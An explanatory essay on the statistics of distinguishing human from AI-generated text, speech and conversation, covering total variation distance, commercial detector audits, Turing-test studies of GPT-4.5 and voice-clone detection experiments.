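The overlap between the two sources limits how well any judge, human or software, can tell them apart. One list could give the probability of each review that guests might write, and a second could give the AI's probabilities for the same reviews. Total variation distance (TV) is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one list into the other. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no review could come from both sources.

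Suppose a judge sees only how a review opens:

| Opening | Human reviews | AI reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complaint | 40% | 20% |
| Praise | 30% | 50% |
| The reason for the trip | 20% | 25% |
| A joke | 10% | 5% |

The AI opens with praise 20 percentage points more often than people do and with the reason for the trip 5 points more often, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.25. The best possible judge answers "AI" for those two openings and "human" for the others, and is right about 75% of the AI reviews and 50% of the human ones, or 62.5% overall.

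Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the general rule, which holds when half of the items come from each source:

```
TV = ½ Σ |P(x if human) − P(x if AI)|      summed over all possible items x

accuracy of the best possible judge = (1 + TV) / 2
```

When either a human or an AI could have produced an item, even a perfect judge, whether a person or software, can only name the more likely source and will sometimes be wrong.

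We can't calculate TV directly, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible reviews, but the same rule lets us use a judge's results to set a minimum for it. If a judge has a hit rate of H and a false alarm rate of F, TV is at least H − F, apart from sampling error. The experienced freelancers labeled 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones as AI, so TV was at least about 0.9 for those articles. The inexperienced freelancers' results show only that it was at least 0.05, which is a weak bound.

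So a judge who succeeds in telling two sources apart puts a lower limit on TV, but a judge's failure doesn't put an upper limit on it, because another judge might succeed. A similarity test can therefore show only that a particular panel or program cannot tell the sources apart by more than the margin.

Software judges can fail as badly as people. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from the past two years on the same 860 documents, using the same prompt to ask whether a person or an AI had written the prose. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. A researcher using only GPT-4o might have concluded that the AI prose was indistinguishable from human prose.

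### One post and fifty posts

A judge who can hardly do better than guessing on one post may still recognize an AI account from many posts. If d′ for a single post is 0.3, TV is about 0.12 and the best possible judge is right 56% of the time. If the posts provide independent evidence and impressions of both sources have the same spread, d′ grows with the square root of the number of posts, as it does with the number of paragraphs in a longer text. Over 50 posts, the total difference between the sources grows 50-fold, but the random variation grows only about sevenfold.

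| Posts from one account | d′ | Best possible accuracy | AI accounts caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 68% | 8% |
| 50 | 2.1 | 86% | 42% |
| 200 | 4.2 | 98% | 97% |

To get these results, the judge has to add up how AI-like each post seems. A moderator who labels each post "human" or "AI" and counts the labels loses some of the evidence. With 50 posts, that moderator would reach a d′ of about 1.7 and be right 80% of the time.

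Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection remains possible with enough independent samples, as long as the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is above zero. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV². If impressions follow bell curves, 95% accuracy requires about 170 posts when TV is 0.1 and about 17,000 when it is 0.01.

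They also tested a simple classifier on text from GPT-2, an early language model. Giving it two passages from the same source, rather than a single passage, raised the area under the ROC curve from 73% to 97%. The square-root rule predicts only about 81%, so the pairing probably changed something besides the amount of evidence.

Posts from one account are rarely independent, because they share a writer or a prompt, and often a topic. In *Sequential Observations of Signals in Noise*, Swets had people listen for faint tones in noise. When the noise was different each time they listened, their ability to detect a tone grew with the square root of the number of observations. He also tested them with noise that was identical each time, which is closer to the problem with accounts. Someone who naturally writes stiffly will seem a little AI-like in every post, so reading more of their posts does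 not correct the mistake.

Even weak dependence makes a large difference. If impressions of posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, 50 posts give a d′ of 0.87 instead of the 2.1 they would give if the impressions were independent, and adding more posts cannot raise it above 0.95.

Dependence between posts can also reveal an AI account. Imagine a forum where half of the members always use British spelling and the other half American, while a chatbot chooses at random for each post. Single posts by the chatbot have the same mix of spellings as single posts by members, so TV is zero. But ten posts by the chatbot will include both spellings 99.8% of the time, which never happens with a member. A platform checking for fake accounts therefore has to test whole accounts, because a test of single posts could miss this difference.

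### Replies meant to sound human

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested how well software recognizes AI text that imitates particular people. They had nine language models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of real users. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies and tested it on replies that were not in the training data.

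When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models also saw ten of the user's own replies and some of the user's related posts. It usually fell by another 5 to 10 points when each model wrote 20 replies and a second program picked the one that seemed most human. Even then, Pagan and colleagues put the classifier's accuracy at 70–80%, so TV was at least 0.4 to 0.6 for a single sentence. If a classifier with 75% accuracy could combine five independent replies from one account, it would be right about 93% of the time.

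Software might succeed where people fail partly because it can measure clues that a reader can hardly estimate from one sentence. Average word length and a toxicity score were among the most useful. Fine-tuning won over expert readers in the Michigan experiment, but it made some models' replies easier for the classifier to recognize.

People did not judge the same replies in the Zurich study, so it cannot show directly that the software did better than they would have. In the closest comparison, the PNAS study of political posts, people picked the AI post 58.6% of the time, but those posts came from other models. The human and AI replies in the Zurich study also answered different messages, so differences in topic may have helped the classifier a little. Most of the models in the Zurich study were small ones that anyone can download.

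### An audit of commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one free one at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. For each human passage, four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote one with similar content and length.

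A detector gives each passage a score from 0 to 1, and the user decides how high a score counts as AI. These are the error rates with a threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Human passages called AI | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram's results mean that TV was at least about 0.97 for each of the four models. The RoBERTa detector correctly labeled at least 98% of the AI passages, but only because it labeled nearly everything as AI.

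Jabarian and Imas emphasize different error rates, measured with the threshold that worked best for each detector and genre. With those thresholds, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, instead of 37%. But they chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes all the detectors look better than they would on new text. Originality.ai's best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so someone with another kind of text would not know which threshold to use.

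The detectors did worse on short passages. Pangram missed 22% of the news passages under 50 words by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%, although the published rates suggest there were only nine such passages. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram still missed few.

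More recent results are similar. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that Pangram 4.1 and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of fully AI-written documents. Of 9,687 human-written documents, Gemini misclassified one as AI-written and Pangram misclassified none.

### When detectors fail

A detector's error rates apply to the kind of text and the models it was tested on. The free detector in the Chicago audit was trained on GPT-2 output. On text from the four newer models, the area under its ROC curve ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and genre, and was often close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

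An unfamiliar kind of text can cause the same problem. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs from mathematics papers written before ChatGPT and had language models write replacements. Pangram 4 flagged only 36% of the proofs by leading models, even when it had the original typesetting code. After Huang and colleagues adjusted its threshold to allow one false alarm per 1,000 human passages, it caught 87.5%. A detector they trained on images of such passages caught 92% at the same false alarm rate. The original 36% was therefore due more to the detector's threshold than to any real similarity between human and AI proofs.

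When detectors disagree about text published today, it is often impossible to check which is right. Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, and it classified 0.5% of them as AI. Those may be false alarms, or Pangram may have missed AI articles.

A detector's error rate on edited text depends on how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-written. In the sample of 860 documents, even Claude Fable 5.2 recognized only 81% of the human texts that an AI had polished or rewritten. But the benchmarks count a text as AI prose however light the editing was, and in one of them the lightest level of editing changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount. Two detectors can therefore disagree about the same essay without either being wrong, so a study has to define "AI-written"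 before it reports an error rate.

Detectors can falsely accuse one group of writers far more often than the average writer. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61.3% of the essays as AI. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors seem to have treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. Other researchers later built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no bias against non-native speakers.

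When AI text is rare, detectors also wrongly flag many human texts, though fewer than the university lecturers would. If 100 of 10,000 student essays were AI-written, GPTZero would flag about 99 of them and 70 human essays at the rates in the Chicago audit, so about four in ten flagged essays would be human-written. Pangram flagged none of 1,992 human passages, but its true error rate could still be up to about 0.15%, or 15 of the 9,900 human essays.

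### Is perfect detection impossible?

Strictly speaking, perfect detection is impossible. It would require a total variation distance (TV) of 1, which means that no text could come from both sources, and a person could in principle write any sentence that a chatbot writes. But detection can still be reliable, since a TV of 0.97 allows 98.5% accuracy.

The stronger argument is that AI text will become so similar to human text that detectors can only guess. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), showed that the area under any detector's ROC curve is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.1, that limit is just under 0.6. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, adds a reason to expect TV to shrink. Developers train language models to predict human text, which reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence (D), a measure of how badly the model's probabilities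 fit human writing. A mathematical result called Pinsker's inequality then limits TV:

```
TV ≤ √(D / 2)
```

As D approaches zero, so does TV, and the best possible accuracy approaches 50%.

The mathematics is correct, but it covers only the case in which the two sources converge. Ganie calls perfect detection "mathematically impossible" in his title, but his abstract limits the claim to AI text that converges to human text. He also proposes a formula by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but does not derive it. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that AI text can approach human text, but they assume that human writing follows a particular mathematical model.

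Convergence would have to be extremely close. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less, D can be at most 0.02 for the whole text. D adds up from word to word, so in a 500-word text it can average only 0.00004 per word. A model that used "that" for 1.1% of its words, where people use it for 1%, would exceed this. One such difference would hardly help a detector, but a model may have hundreds.

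Training can also make a model's writing less human-like. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. In the Zurich study, models with this extra training were easier to recognize than the versions without it. A model with 70 billion parameters was no more human-like than much smaller ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that models will come to write like humans just by getting larger.

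The detectors' results are more direct evidence. The Chicago audit's results imply a TV of at least about 0.97 for four models from 2025, and those of Desai and colleagues imply a similar lower limit for a wide range of AI documents. A TV of 0.1 or less would have limited any detector to 55% accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI texts.

AI companies' models also write differently from one another. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. It named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models cannot all have converged on the same human writing, because their texts would then be indistinguishable from one another too.

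None of this rules out convergence in the future, or for some kinds of text now. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist and a mathematician write very differently. A model could come very close to one kind of human writing and still be easy to recognize in others. The best evidence that it had come this close would be that new detectors, trained on its output and tested on fresh texts, repeatedly failed to beat chance by more than a small margin. To show the same for a whole account, researchers would have to give the detectors many posts at a time.

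## What Turing-style tests of chatbots have shown

Readers of an essay or a post have to judge the text as it stands. In a Turing test, the judge can ask questions and follow up on suspicious answers, so a chatbot has to keep imitating a person in a conversation that the judge steers. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that judges who chatted with a person and the language model GPT-4.5 at the same time took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. GPT-4.5 therefore imitated a person very well, but the result is poor evidence that judges perceived no difference, because they would then have picked it only about half the time.

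### Turing's 70 percent

The British mathematician Alan Turing described his imitation game in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, known only as X and Y, and then says which is which. The machine tries to mislead the judge, and the person tries to help. Turing expected that within about fifty years computers would be so good at the game that an average judge, given five minutes to ask questions, would tell the two apart correctly at most 70% of the time.

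Some people later turned this prediction into a pass mark of 30% of judges fooled. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, which led to reports that it had passed the Turing test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, treating 30% as a pass mark confuses the test with a forecast about it, since the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. The trial was also very small, as were those in which PC Therapist (1991) and Cleverbot (2011) fooled at least half of their judges. If 10 out of 30 judges are fooled, for example, the 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy reaches 81%, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is below 70%.

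Judge accuracy of 70% would be a very lax margin for indistinguishability. It corresponds to a d′ of 0.74 when judges compare two partners, and means that they mistake the machine for the human 30% of the time. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, came close to that rate in one of Jones and Bergen's panels, where 27% of judges picked it over a real person.

Many researchers prefer a pass mark of 50%, because that is what guessing would produce in Turing's game. But showing that accuracy is close to 50% requires a similarity test, and finding no significant difference from 50% is not enough.

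### One partner or two

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes Turing's game as a series of forced choices in which the judge does no better than chance. The game is therefore a 2-AFC test with conversations as the items. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, Turing described a simpler form, in which a jury questions one partner at a time. He wanted some partners to be real people, so that the jury could not answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. This two-party form, with one judge and one partner, is a single-item test.

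The sensitivity of the judges follows from different figures in the two forms:

```
two-party form      d′ = z(share of people judged human) − z(share of AI judged human)
three-party form    d′ = √2 × z(share of games in which the judge picks the human)
```

In the two-party form, where each judge talks to a single partner, 50% has no special meaning, because the share of partners judged human also depends on how readily judges call a partner human. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) therefore uses 50% as the benchmark only for the three-party form. For the two-party form, it compares how often the machine is judged human with how often real people are.

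Jones and Bergen point out two more advantages of the three-party form. The judge can compare the machine directly with a person instead of with an idea of how people behave, and the judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is human.

### GPT-4 in the two-party form

Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people online for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). A fifth served as human partners. Each of the others had one conversation of up to five minutes and then said whether the partner was a human or an AI. The researchers had told GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 to act like a young person who writes briefly, uses slang, makes some spelling mistakes and doesn't take the game very seriously.

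| Partner | Judged human | d′ against people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 67% | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 |

Jones and Bergen decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if the rate at which judges called it human was not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's was. GPT-4 passed by that rule. But judges called people human more often than they called GPT-4 human, a difference Jones and Bergen report as significant (p = .017). The same data are therefore also evidence that judges could, to some extent, tell GPT-4 from a person.

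That evidence is a little weaker than the published p-value suggests. With about 100 judges in each group, the rounded percentages for people and GPT-4 give a p-value of about .06. But the judges treated the two GPT models much alike, and combining them gives a p-value of about .01 for the difference from people. For GPT-4 alone, the 95% interval for d′ runs from about zero to 0.7. The best estimate, 0.34, corresponds to picking the human from a pair 60% of the time, so this experiment is far from showing that the difference is small.

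The judges' bias towards answering "human" also helped GPT-4 pass. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have called 43% of the GPT-4 partners and 57% of the people human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) kept its title in the published version, although its abstract states that judges called GPT-4 human less often than they did actual people.

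### GPT-4.5 against a person

For the three-party study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 online workers. In each game, the judge had two chats on a split screen for up to five minutes, one with another participant and one with an AI, and then picked the human. Everyone played four games as a judge and four as a human partner. No judge met the same AI twice, so each verdict on a given AI comes from a different person and a new conversation, which avoids most of the problems with repeated judgments.

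The language models played with one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to be an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. After exclusions there were 1,023 games:

| AI partner | Undergraduates who picked the AI | Online workers who picked the AI | d′, undergraduates | d′, online workers |
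| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | −0.71 | −0.98 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 0.16 | −0.54 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 1.37 | 0.94 |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 185 of its 254 games. If they had perceived no difference between it and the people, a result this far from half would occur less than once in a billion experiments. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time. The online workers distinguished GPT-4.5 from people at least as well as they distinguished ELIZA from people, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

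LLaMa's overall result looks more like a tie, but it averages two panels that judged it differently. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a 56% win rate and calls LLaMa statistically indistinguishable from the humans it played against. The win rate was 65% among online workers and 45% among undergraduates, a gap too large to put down to chance (p of about .002). The online workers did perceive a difference, but they again tended to mistake the AI for the human. The 90% interval for the undergraduates' accuracy runs from about 46% to 63%, so their 108 games do not rule out that they can identify the human 60% of the time.

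### Too convincing to be indistinguishable?

Jones and Bergen argue that a chatbot still passes the Turing test when judges pick it as the human more often than they pick the real person, although some might object that this makes the two distinguishable. They say Turing's question is whether a judge can reliably identify the human, and a judge who picks the machine 73% of the time has not done so. They concede that a score near 50% is a null result that might come from judges who were guessing. They consider a score significantly above 50% more robust evidence because guessing is unlikely to produce it, though they know of nobody who has required such a score for a pass.

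Jones and Bergen's second argument is that some people are also more convincing than others. If two real people competed, one might win more often because of personality or a way with words. A chatbot can likewise be more convincing than most people, just as it might write better poems than most, and it would be odd to count this against it. The judge compares each partner with an idea of what humans and machines are like, so a partner who fits the judge's idea of a human unusually well will win. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human partners might have done equally well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

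They also reject the suggestion that the models won through superficial tricks. A machine can lose because of a superficial flaw, such as a stilted phrase, but to win it has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it is compared with. They don't think tricks alone can achieve that.

There is a good case for saying that GPT-4.5 passed, since Turing's test only requires the machine to mislead the judge, and GPT-4.5 did. Some people could plausibly match its record of winning 73% of games. If the spread in how human people seem is half as large as the noise in a judge's impression of one partner, about one person in 30 would win at least 73% of games against randomly chosen opponents. If the spread is as large as the noise, about one in seven would.

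Being comparable to an unusually convincing person does not make GPT-4.5 "indistinguishable" from people. Jones and Bergen also use that word, writing in their introduction that a machine with a 50% pass rate in the three-party form is indistinguishable from a human. Two groups drawn at random from the same population would each win half of the games against the other, however much their members differed. GPT-4.5 won far more than half, so its conversations did not look to judges like a random sample of people's conversations. This difference hardly matters to a fraudster, but a platform that wants to find the fraudster's accounts can study thousands of conversations to learn how GPT-4.5's differ from those of people.

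### What catching ELIZA shows

Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as a positive control in both studies. Judges in the three-party games picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, a d′ of about 1. This shows that the interface worked and that many judges were paying attention, but not that the panel would have noticed a difference a third as large.

ELIZA may have won 23% of games because many judges were guessing. If every attentive judge recognized ELIZA, and guesses were wrong half the time, judges must have guessed in about 46% of the games. That much guessing would also make a better chatbot seem harder to detect. If attentive judges could tell it from a person 60% of the time, the whole panel would do so only about 55% of the time. Jones and Bergen found another explanation in the judges' comments. Many judges were paying attention but thought ELIZA was human because it was rude or sarcastic,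 and they wrongly assumed an AI would not be.

The models with the plain prompt are a more demanding control than ELIZA. Undergraduates playing against GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with this prompt identified the human in 72% to 74% of games. Online workers did so in 58% and 53%, neither significantly above guessing. By the researchers' rule, GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt therefore passed the test with the online workers but failed it with the undergraduates. Both panels recognized ELIZA, so the ELIZA games did not reveal this difference between them.

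Jones and Bergen suggest that undergraduates had more in common with their human partners and could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch. If so, the undergraduates were a better panel for finding a difference, while the online workers were closer to strangers who meet on the internet. (The models got some of the same background, such as the list of current psychology courses, but presumably not the gossip.)

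### Prompts, questions and time

Jones and Bergen chose the persona in an exploratory study with five prompts and seven language models. They then tested the best combinations in new games, so a lucky first round did not inflate the 73%, but the figure does describe the best they could find. With the plain prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the person in only 36% of games. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could train the same behavior into a model without any prompt. Their answer is reasonable if the claim names the prompt. The claim "GPT-4.5 is indistinguishable from a human" leaves it out, and would be wrong for either prompt, because judges picked GPT-4.5 more often than the person when it used the persona and less often when it used the plain prompt.

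Judges could ask whatever they liked, but most did not use that freedom effectively. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humor and experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Judges were most accurate in the few games where they typed nonsense, said something strange or tried a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful.

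These findings are hard to turn into advice because judges who try unusual questions may just be better judges, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge. A question that works against one model may also fail against the next. In their two-party study, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. Judges' most accurate reasons for a verdict included a partner's ignorance. Some correctly decided that a partner was human because the partner didn't know something any AI should know.

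Neither study found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were better judges. The judges got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn that a witness who seemed like a shy teenager and used slang was usually the machine.

To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of exactly 15 minutes with 205 online workers. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The median conversation had 22 messages, up from eight.

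| AI partner, 15 minutes | Judges who picked the AI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, persona | 59% | 53–66% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 49–62% |
| ELIZA | 17% | 11–24% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that both language models still pass. Judges didn't learn to identify the human in 15 minutes. But neither result supports a claim that the models are indistinguishable from people, even with a generous margin of 40% to 60%, because both intervals extend beyond 60%.

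LLaMa's win rate among online workers was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in 15-minute games. The drop may be due to chance (p of about .11), or it may mean that some judges were beginning to label the players correctly, in which case longer games could push the win rate below 50%. In the five-minute study, judges were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa, but in the 15-minute study the number of messages made no difference. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more.

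### Nine right out of ten

While Jones and Bergen were reporting passes, Restrepo Echavarría published an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 failed. He ran ten three-party tests, and the judges identified the human in nine. The judges said they could tell because the machine answered more intelligently than the person. He also argued that nobody had yet reported a minimally serious Turing test of ChatGPT-4.

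Giunti disputes both the conclusion and the claim about earlier tests, and objects to the small number of trials and the single prompt. The number of trials is a weaker objection than it seems. Guessing would produce nine or more correct answers out of ten only 1.1% of the time, so even this small experiment is good evidence that its judges could tell the chatbot from a human. But it doesn't show how reliably they could do so. The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, and judges with a true accuracy of 70% would get nine or more right about 15% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both Turing's prediction and near-perfect detection.

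The single prompt is a more serious limitation. Ten games with one prompt reveal little about what the model could do with others. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5 went from losing most of its games to winning most of them when the prompt changed. Their judges identified the human in 78% of games against GPT-4o with the plain prompt, which is consistent with Restrepo Echavarría's nine out of ten. The two sides got similar results from similar set-ups and drew conclusions about "ChatGPT" or "LLMs" in general.

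*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed the Turing test and therefore show signs of thinking, people who accept the pass but deny the thinking, and people who deny the pass. Only the disagreement over whether the models passed is about the judges' scores, and specifying a margin and naming the prompt would settle much of it.

### Reading someone else's conversation

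Turing tests are labor-intensive because every game occupies two people at once. Researchers can get more from each conversation by asking other judges to read the transcript and say whether the partner was human. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test. The readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had asked the questions. The readers called the best GPT-4 partner human in 78% of cases and real people human in only 58%, which gives a d′ of about −0.6.

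The questioners had come from social media and the readers were undergraduates, so the 16-point gap might have come from the choice of judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison with undergraduates in both roles, alternating between the two parts of the experiment so that timing could not explain a difference. The questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, but the difference was not significant. The published test statistic is still consistent with questioners having an advantage of up to about 13 points, so it is too early to treat reading and questioning as equivalent.

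Rathi and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same transcripts. It was right only 49% of the time, and they conclude that it was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. Their figures for each kind of partner suggest otherwise:

| Judge | AI partners recognized | People recognized | Correct overall | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questioners | 60% | 71% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
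| Readers | 53% | 73% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 92% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity was about the same as the readers'. It scored badly because it called 81% of partners human, although nearly two-thirds of the transcripts came from AI partners. Someone using GPT-4o to screen conversations could correct most of this bias by asking it for a rating and moving the threshold.

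These d′ values are all averages over ten AI partners, from ELIZA to a GPT-4o persona with slang and spelling mistakes. Readers judged that persona to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. The other partners must have been much easier to recognize as AI, which the averages don't show.

Transcripts suit some claims better than live games do. Many more people read a public argument on social media than take part in it, and reading a transcript is closer to what they do. Transcripts also make it faster to screen judges. Forty live games of five minutes each take more than three hours, while the readers in these studies read 50 transcripts each. But readers depend on questions somebody else thought of, and they can't see how long a partner took to reply.

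### A stronger version

A better test would begin with a claim such as "After 15 minutes of text chat with a person and with this model under these prompts, adults recruited online pick the human in 45% to 55% of games." Showing this takes nearly 1,100 games if the true rate is 50%, or about 550 hours of people's time at half an hour per game. Widening the range to 40% to 60% reduces this to about 270 games and 135 hours. Jones and Bergen's two largest samples for a single model and prompt, with both panels combined, were 254 and 247 games, so a university laboratory could easily run the test with the wider range.

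The controls should cover a range of differences, and one of them should be about the size of the margin.

| Comparison | What it checks |
| --- | --- |
| A person and ELIZA | Judges are awake and understand the task |
| A person and a recent model with a plain prompt | Judges notice a moderate difference |
| A person and a model that an earlier panel beat in about 60% of games | Judges notice a difference just outside the margin |
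| An ordinary person and a person who plays the persona | How far the persona alone sways judges |

The last comparison, in which people play the 19-year-old character against ordinary people, would test Jones and Bergen's remark about that character. If the people playing the character also win 73% of their games, judges were responding to the character, and the fair opponent for GPT-4.5 is a person with the same instructions. If they win only half their games, the instructions alone do not explain GPT-4.5's win rate.

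The AI should also play many characters, because an AI with a single persona resembles one very consistent person, however many games it plays. Fifty characters with the ages, jobs and moods of the human participants would be a fairer sample, and would keep judges from learning to recognize a single persona. The human partners also need a reason to try. A bored student who answers "idk" for five minutes makes any chatbot seem more human by comparison, so the researcher could pay human partners a bonus whenever the judge recognizes them as human, and pay judges for correct answers.

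The researcher should run the test with two panels. The first would be unscreened, with one game per judge and no feedback. For the second, the researcher could screen candidates on transcripts from older models and keep those who do well twice. These judges would play 20 live games and learn the right answer after each, but only the last ten would count. GPT-4.5 would probably fail with the second panel. Judges in Jones and Bergen's games picked it as the human 73% of the time, so judges with the same perception could reach 73% accuracy by learning from feedback that they were picking the wrong partner and reversing their choices. If the second panel's accuracy against a chatbot stayed between 45% and 55%, that would support a much stronger claim than Jones and Bergen's games can.

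Repeating a test also requires the model to remain available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, which had won 73% of its games, before the 15-minute study, so the researchers could not test it with more time. LLaMa's weights are free to download, so anyone can run its games again with better judges.

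## Testing impersonation, persuasion and deception

A company that sells synthetic voices for audiobooks hopes that listeners won't notice the difference from human voices, so it has to show that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. When fraudsters call a bank's customers using cloned voices, the bank hopes the customers will notice. Anyone who assures the bank that they would has to show that the difference is large enough to prevent most of the harm.

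### The seller and the bank

Suppose the seller plays each of 400 listeners one recording by a human narrator and one by a clone, asks which is the AI's, and sets a margin of 55%. If 212 listeners (53%) answer correctly, the similarity test gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the data do not rule out an accuracy of 55%. The seller would have needed 203 or fewer correct answers to rule that out. A difference test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.13, which does not justify advertising that nobody can tell.

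The bank's margin depends on how much damage successful calls do. Suppose it expects 1,000 calls a year in cloned voices, loses $5,000 each time one succeeds, and can bear $500,000 in losses a year. At most 100 calls may succeed, so customers have to notice at least 90% of the clones. An evaluator who plays a clone to 200 customers can claim that rate only if at least 188 of them notice it, because a result that high would occur just 3% of the time if the true rate were 90%.

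Now suppose that only 120 of the 200 notice the clone, while 66 of another 200 wrongly suspect a real voice. The difference is highly significant, so people can tell to some extent. But at that detection rate, 400 of the 1,000 calls would succeed and cost $2 million. The bank also needs a limit on false alarms, because customers could stop every clone by hanging up on everybody.

### Some human or one particular human

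A cloned voice can pass as human or as a particular person, such as a customer's daughter. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 speakers, using two recorded answers from each.

In the identity experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI to them. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. When the clips came from two different people whom software had matched for similar voices, the figure was 11%.

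The clones therefore did far better than human sound-alikes (though these were the closest matches in the collection, not trained impressionists). Listeners still treated the clones differently from the real speakers. About 59% answered "same" for every real pair, but only 27% did so for every pair with a clone. People can also hear a difference and still decide that it is the same person, since anyone may have a cold or a bad microphone. An 83% acceptance rate is useful to a fraudster, but it doesn't show that the clone is indistinguishable from its original.

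The listeners had never heard these speakers before, whereas a parent has heard a daughter's voice for years. Testing a claim that a clone would fool relatives therefore requires relatives as judges.

In a test of whether voice clones pass as real voices, 300 people listened to two labeled examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then heard one clip at a time and said which kind it was. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

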